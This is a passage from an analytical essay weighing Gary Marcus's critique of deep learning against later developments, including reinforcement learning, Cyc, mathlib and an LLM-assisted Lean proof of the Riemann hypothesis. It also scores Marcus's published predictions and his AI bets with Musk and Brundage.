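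These results support half of Marcus's claim. Access to a command line made a very large difference, and even mini-SWE-agent is a hybrid by his definition, so the results do not show that a pure LLM would be enough. But once models had that access, improving the models helped much more than the elaborate harness had. Marcus explains well why a coding agent beats a chatbot without tools, but his account is a poor explanation of why coding agents improved so much in a year.

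It doesn't follow that scaling explains the improvement, because developers had also changed how they trained the models. They made much more use of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code or comparing a number with the known answer. In the simplest version, training moves the network's weights in the direction

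(r − b) ∇log p(y),

where y is one attempt, p(y) is the probability the model gave it, r is its score and b is the average score of the attempts at that problem. Attempts that score above average become more likely, and those below average less likely. The model thus learns from its own successes, including ways of using tools that no person demonstrated.

Both sides can cite this method as support. The scoring program is symbolic, and Marcus has pointed out that developers also train models on data generated by symbolic rules. But the result is still a neural network that can work without the scoring program after training, and developers can improve it by using more computing power for practice, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson. Such gains do not refute Marcus's forecast about larger training corpora, but they count against the broader impression that deep learning was running out of room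 to improve.

### Cyc, mathlib and built-in knowledge

Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense that Marcus used to illustrate his last three steps, has grown to more than 25 million axioms. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed combining it with LLMs. An LLM produces plausible text, while Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of the knowledge behind it. They listed 16 things a trustworthy AI should be able to do and argued that it would need both approaches.

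The two men had tried the most obvious connection, asking GPT-3 to translate a question into CycL, Cyc's logical language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. GPT-3's translation looked right at first and amazed the Cyc team, but on closer reading it described the date as touching the object. GPT-3 was already three years old, though, and its failure is weak evidence about later models, which write formal languages far better.

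Few researchers outside Lenat's company took up Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a paper sympathetic to the project, describes its reception as lukewarm and suggests that its closed, proprietary system may be the reason. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected to the approach itself, telling Nature that turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea" because everyday rules have so many exceptions. For example, Cyc had a rule that people love their children, which isn't true of everyone.

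LLMs instead picked up their common sense from text. Marcus calls them a partial and unreliable substitute for an explicit knowledge base. His criticism is fair when it comes to inspection, because nobody can look inside an LLM and read its beliefs about bottles. But the leading models now rarely fail simple questions about everyday situations, so they have acquired much of the knowledge he wanted, though not in the explicit form he called for.

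Developers also did not give the leading LLMs the built-in frameworks for time, space and causality that Marcus recommended. The Transformer marks word order but has no built-in representation of objects, places or causes. Starting assumptions can still greatly reduce the amount of data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, used a network to recognize objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they were related. She estimated that a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her hybrid needed a tenth as many, and it reached 92% with a hundredth as many. LLM developers had enough text to manage without this reduction, but much less data is available in robotics.

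The nearest thing to the knowledge base Marcus wanted is mathlib, the main library for Lean, a programming language in which people write proofs that a computer can check. Volunteers have written over two million lines of definitions and theorems for it. The knowledge is explicit and abstract, so a theorem about all whole numbers holds even for numbers nobody has ever used. Unlike Cyc, mathlib is open to everyone, and LLMs can write Lean. But it contains nothing about kettles or dry cleaners, and it can't represent the claim that some of the liquid will *probably* escape. It therefore meets the second step well for mathematics but not at all for common sense.

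### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a mathematician and an LLM used Lean and mathlib to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. Apart from some well-understood cases, the hypothesis says, the function is zero only where the real part of s is ½. This puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean.

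Alpöge has described how he and Claude divided the work. He had prepared for the problem since his student days, and he saw how two quite different ideas might combine in a simplified setting. He then steered the work toward the corresponding setting for the real problem. The plan adapted Sergei Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves by using functions that vanish several times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this, so he and Claude imitated it with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested making the chain about √X steps long for a sum over numbers up to X.

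The chain yields a bound on certain sums over primes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the remaining steps, in which the bound rules out zeros with a real part above ½ and a symmetry of the function then rules out those below. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, in areas of mathematics he had not mastered, and that he released the proof before he fully understood it.

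Mathlib supplied the formal statement of the hypothesis and the mathematics the proof builds on. Lean made it possible to be certain of the proof, whose 17 million lines no person could have checked by reading. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorem Alpöge had proved exactly matched Mathlib's statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions.

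Two days after the release, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. Marcus wrote that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work, and doubted that current AI could have done it alone. The work had also depended on Lean, which he described as symbolic AI, and on a library that exists only for mathematics. He compared the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but didn't change much outside chess.

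Much of this is right. The proof is a clear case of a network and a symbolic system achieving together what neither had achieved alone, and the symbolic system provided the reliability. Anthropic's experience also supports Marcus on the need for guidance. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, but found a lesser new result about the zeta function while trying.

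Still, Marcus gives Claude too little credit. Lean checks proofs and can fill in routine steps, but it did not come up with the argument. The new library is about eight times the size of mathlib, so most of its formal mathematics did not exist beforehand. In 2020 Marcus complained that people had to translate everything into logic before Cyc could use it, and here an LLM did much of that translation. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue's hardware could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that people also use to write software.

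Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the opposing reading from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He also pointed out that a week earlier forecasters had not expected a proof until about 2035.

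Yudkowsky and Marcus both think the methods work where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how much of the world is like that. Software often comes with tests, though passing them is weaker evidence than a Lean proof. Medicine has clinical trials, which take years, and no test can certify that a contract was negotiated well. Marcus's third step was about these less tidy problems, where the reasoner has to fill in missing facts, as with the child and the cookie jar. The Riemann proof is excellent evidence that AI can now take part in very long and reliable reasoning, so "little progress" is too harsh a verdict for mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning from incomplete information, because every premise in Lean is explicit.

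## How good is Marcus's forecasting record?

The 2020 paper is hard to score because it gives so few dates or thresholds. For example, Marcus saw "no hope of achieving robust intelligence" without systems that have what he and Davis called deep understanding. This claim can't be refuted unless somebody builds robust AI, and even then people could argue over whether the system understands deeply. The dispute over his record has therefore moved to his later essays, yearly predictions and bets, most of which are easier to check.

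### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He opened with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus pointed out that deep learning had not yet replaced a single radiologist.

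His main target was the "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had described in 2020. They found that an LLM's average error in predicting text, L, falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows:

L(N) = (C/N)ᵅ,

where C is a constant and α is about 0.076. Each doubling of N therefore cuts the error by about 5%. Diminishing returns are part of this law, since every further 5% costs twice as many parameters, so they do not show that the law has failed.

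In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus named two of his earlier objections as central. He had argued that getting better at predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that scaling laws were "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law for computer chips.

Several AI leaders ridiculed the essay. Yann LeCun joked that even cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Elon Musk was still sharing a meme on the subject in June 2024.

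If the title of Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" meant that AI was about to stop improving, it was badly wrong. GPT-4 appeared a year later, followed by reasoning models and coding agents. But Marcus did not predict a halt when he discussed scaling. He wrote only that the scaling laws might not last, and hardly any outcome could contradict that. The claim most worth scoring is that more data and computing power alone would not take LLMs to AGI, which he defines as intelligence with roughly human flexibility and reliability. That has held so far, but developers also changed their training methods, so nobody knows how far scaling alone would have gone.

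Marcus reviewed the essay twice. In March 2024, he went through it claim by claim in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and marked most of it "still true". He would have softened the title slightly to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. Some of the claims he reviewed were never forecasts, such as his remark that Google's LaMDA chatbot was "flighty". He also wrote that there was still no commercial rollout of driverless cars, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

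In February 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus argued that the industry had come to agree with him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had recently said that scaling laws "are not physical laws" and compared them to Moore's law. Marcus deserves credit for making the same point more than two years earlier. But Nadella was welcoming a debate about whether the laws had hit a wall, without saying that they had.

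Marcus conceded in the same review that his essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work". Deep Research is an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, and Marcus noted that it still made up facts. He also counted reasoning models in his favor because they had needed a new technique. That supports his claim about pure scaling but not the essay's title, since reasoning models are also deep learning.

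### The seven predictions for 2024

On 10 March 2024, the day of his first review, Marcus posted seven predictions for the year. At the end of the year, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money". He noted one possible caveat, o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released.

In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, scored the list at Marcus's request. He reversed each prediction and asked which version better described what had happened. This makes vague predictions easier to judge, because the scorer has to say what would have counted as a miss.

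| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Habryka's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | There were over 20, from more than 10 companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over competitors) | 0.8 | Competition was strong, but the leaders stayed the same |
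| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Nobody had found one |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies were adopting AI extremely fast |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia made huge profits, and few companies shared the rest |

Marcus's predictions score 3.25 out of 7 in total. He did best on hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make up and present as fact. He predicted that nobody would find a robust solution in 2024, and nobody did. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus traced his first warning about this problem in neural networks to 2001.

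Marcus's prediction that 2024 would bring no massive advance fared badly. Habryka thought reasoning models clearly qualified as one, since OpenAI had published o3's test results before the year ended. Marcus answered that practically everybody had expected GPT-5, and that he deserved credit for naming a specific yardstick. He has a point, because in January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving that year at 76%. But he had mentioned GPT-5 only in parentheses, after the words "no massive advance", so an advance under another name should count against him, and half credit seems fair.

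Habryka scored the prediction about profits too harshly. "Split 7–10 ways" clearly refers to the companies that make the models, not to Nvidia, which sells them chips, and most of those companies were losing money. With full credit for profits and half for GPT-5, the total rises to 4.65. The zero for adoption is also debatable. A US Census Bureau survey showed business use of AI growing at about 78% a year, but use that starts low can grow that fast and still be modest, and Marcus objected that trying a product is not the same as adopting it. Habryka thought 4 out of 7 would be a reasonable score and 5 a stretch, and either is closer to the truth than Marcus's 7.

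One LessWrong commenter suggested that Marcus could have avoided the argument over GPT-5 by predicting that larger-scale training on text would not produce a system, released in 2024, that improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The commenter thought this prediction would have been fairly clearly correct, but also uncontroversial among people they knew.

Marcus admitted some mistakes in his own review. He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, and after it raised money at a valuation of over $150 billion, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He also said AI-generated misinformation had so far done less harm than he had feared.

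### The predictions for 2025

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence: 17 high, six medium and two low. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. One of the 17 only reaffirmed three predictions he had made just before the o3 announcement. The other 16 were these:

| High-confidence prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
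|---|---|
| No AGI | Correct |
| No single system solves more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | Probably correct, though no panel ruled on it |
| Profits from AI models stay modest or nonexistent | Correct |
| Little US regulation to protect consumers; much of the world looks to Europe | Correct on the US, doubtful on Europe, which proposed delaying parts of its own AI law |
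| AI safety institutes have little legal authority | Correct |
| Unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors persist (three predictions) | Correct, but very safe |
| Agents get endless hype but stay far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | Disputable |
| No humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie, the cartoon housekeeper | Correct |
| OpenAI previews products months before they are solid and widely available | Mostly correct; o3 took about four months |
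| Few if any radiologists lose their jobs to AI | Correct |
| Driverless cars stay limited to a modest number of cities | Correct |
| Copyright lawsuits continue | Correct |
| Power use rises, and few companies disclose theirs | Correct |
| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | Correct |

So Marcus's count is close to fair. The prediction about agents is the most open to challenge, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74% on SWE-bench and software is not a very narrow use. But the model still failed about a quarter of the tasks, which is hardly reliable.

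The high score is less impressive than it looks, because most of these predictions were that little would change. Copyright cases take years, for example, so some were almost certain to continue.

Even Marcus's "no AGI" prediction had a prominent opponent. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2024). Marcus was right, but Fortune had noted at the time that Musk's forecasts are often premature, so beating him is weak evidence of skill. The prediction about the Brundage tasks was a little bolder, since in September 2025 a play-money market listed on Mantic's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* still gave a 28% chance that an AI would solve more than four of them that year.

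Marcus misjudged investors again when he predicted, with medium confidence, that the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025. OpenAI's valuation rose to $500 billion that year.

### The bets with Musk and Brundage

Marcus has also offered to put money on his views. In 2022, after Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these five things in 2029:

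1. Watch a movie and explain accurately what is going on.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
5. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Other people added to the stake, which reached $500,000 within days (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Musk never replied. He also ignored an offer to bet $1 million on his 2025 forecast. An investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising that bet to $10 million.

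Marcus may have been lucky that Musk didn't take the first bet. In a related forecast shown in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would meet more than two of Marcus's conditions before 2030.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. On 30 December 2024, he and Marcus agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above about 91%, while Marcus needs only about a 9% chance. A win for Marcus would show that Brundage was overconfident, but would reveal little about how confident Marcus had been. In early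 January 2025, Metaculus users gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

The tasks also favor Marcus. Three of them require AI to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement. Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one of these three, because the other seven tasks aren't enough.

On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The evidence by December 2026 was more mixed:

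| Task in the Brundage bet | Evidence by December 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new movie, including its jokes and plot twists | Vision is the leading models' main weakness on easy questions | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Leading models rarely fail easy questions about text, though a whole novel is harder | Probably close |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations | LLMs write fluently and can look up sources, but can still make things up | Unclear |
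| Master a new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | This takes good vision as well as fast learning | Unclear |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | A harness can check that every cited case exists | Probably close |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Agents write long programs, but passing tests does not rule out bugs | Not shown |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Depends heavily on the judges' taste | Not shown |
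| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Depends heavily on the judges' taste | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement | Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a mathematician guided it | Not shown by that proof |
| Translate arbitrary proofs into a form a computer can check | Claude did much of this for the Riemann proof | Probably close |

"Approximately zero" is defensible if a task counts as solved only when a system has met its full wording. But the bet is more lenient. The judges are to decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage put at around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges can count a task even if nobody has built a system for it. Marcus also wrote before the Riemann proof came out in November.

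That proof is strong but not conclusive evidence on the last task. To pass, an AI must translate 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and one success with an expert's help does not show that it could. On this evidence, Brundage was still well short of the eight tasks he needs, with about a year left.

### Moving goalposts and safe predictions

Critics often accuse Marcus of moving the goalposts. Benjamin Todd makes a version of this complaint in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, saying that later models solve the failures Marcus lists. Marcus's bets are a good way to check the accusation because he wrote down the terms. Four of the five tasks from 2022 reappear in the Brundage bet, and the wording for code and proofs has hardly changed. In June 2024 Marcus amended the 2022 offer to require that a single system do all three tasks, which made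 the bet harder to win. But he called the change a clarification, and it fits a bet about general intelligence. The proof task in the Brundage bet later became easier, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. It now covers only proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or close to them.

The overall standard did rise, though. In 2022 Marcus was willing to concede that AGI had arrived if AI managed three of five tasks. The 2024 bet requires eight tasks, so if AI did all four that reappear from 2022, Brundage would be only halfway to winning. One reader commented at the time that writing Pulitzer-caliber books or making Nobel-caliber discoveries goes well beyond AGI, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. Still, Brundage accepted these terms. He and Marcus agreed that eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, which leaves open whether fewer would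 be weaker evidence.

The criticism that Marcus makes safe predictions is more justified. In 2022 he offered to bet that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting unrestricted access to it. Alexander declined because he expected the same result. Since they agreed, the prediction can't be used to judge which of them understands AI better. The same is true of many items on the 2025 list, although warning the public about hallucinations was useful while companies were promoting their products.

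Marcus is less certain than he sounds in his headlines about whether returns on LLMs are diminishing, the question that divides him from his critics. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, his reply to the journalist, he said he would bet a lot that they were, or soon would be, but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, praised him in July 2026 for making falsifiable predictions, even though Miles thought they had turned out poorly.

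The largest outside assessment of Marcus's claims is Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. Goldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's Substack posts since May 2022 and score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, the models rated more as supported than contradicted. In a discussion on Frontpage, Goldblatt added that they rated 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported, but 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. Claims that deep learning was hitting a wall scored worst, and Marcus made more of them as the contrary evidence grew.

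The method provides only weak evidence of Marcus's accuracy. No person checked the scores, and Goldblatt acknowledged that the main set doesn't record the evidence for each one. Another participant found that many "supported" claims were vague, obvious or matters of opinion, such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." In any overall percentage, a remark like that counts as much as a forecast about AGI. The differences between topics are more informative, and they fit the yearly lists, in which Marcus did much better on the technical weaknesses of LLMs than on investors.
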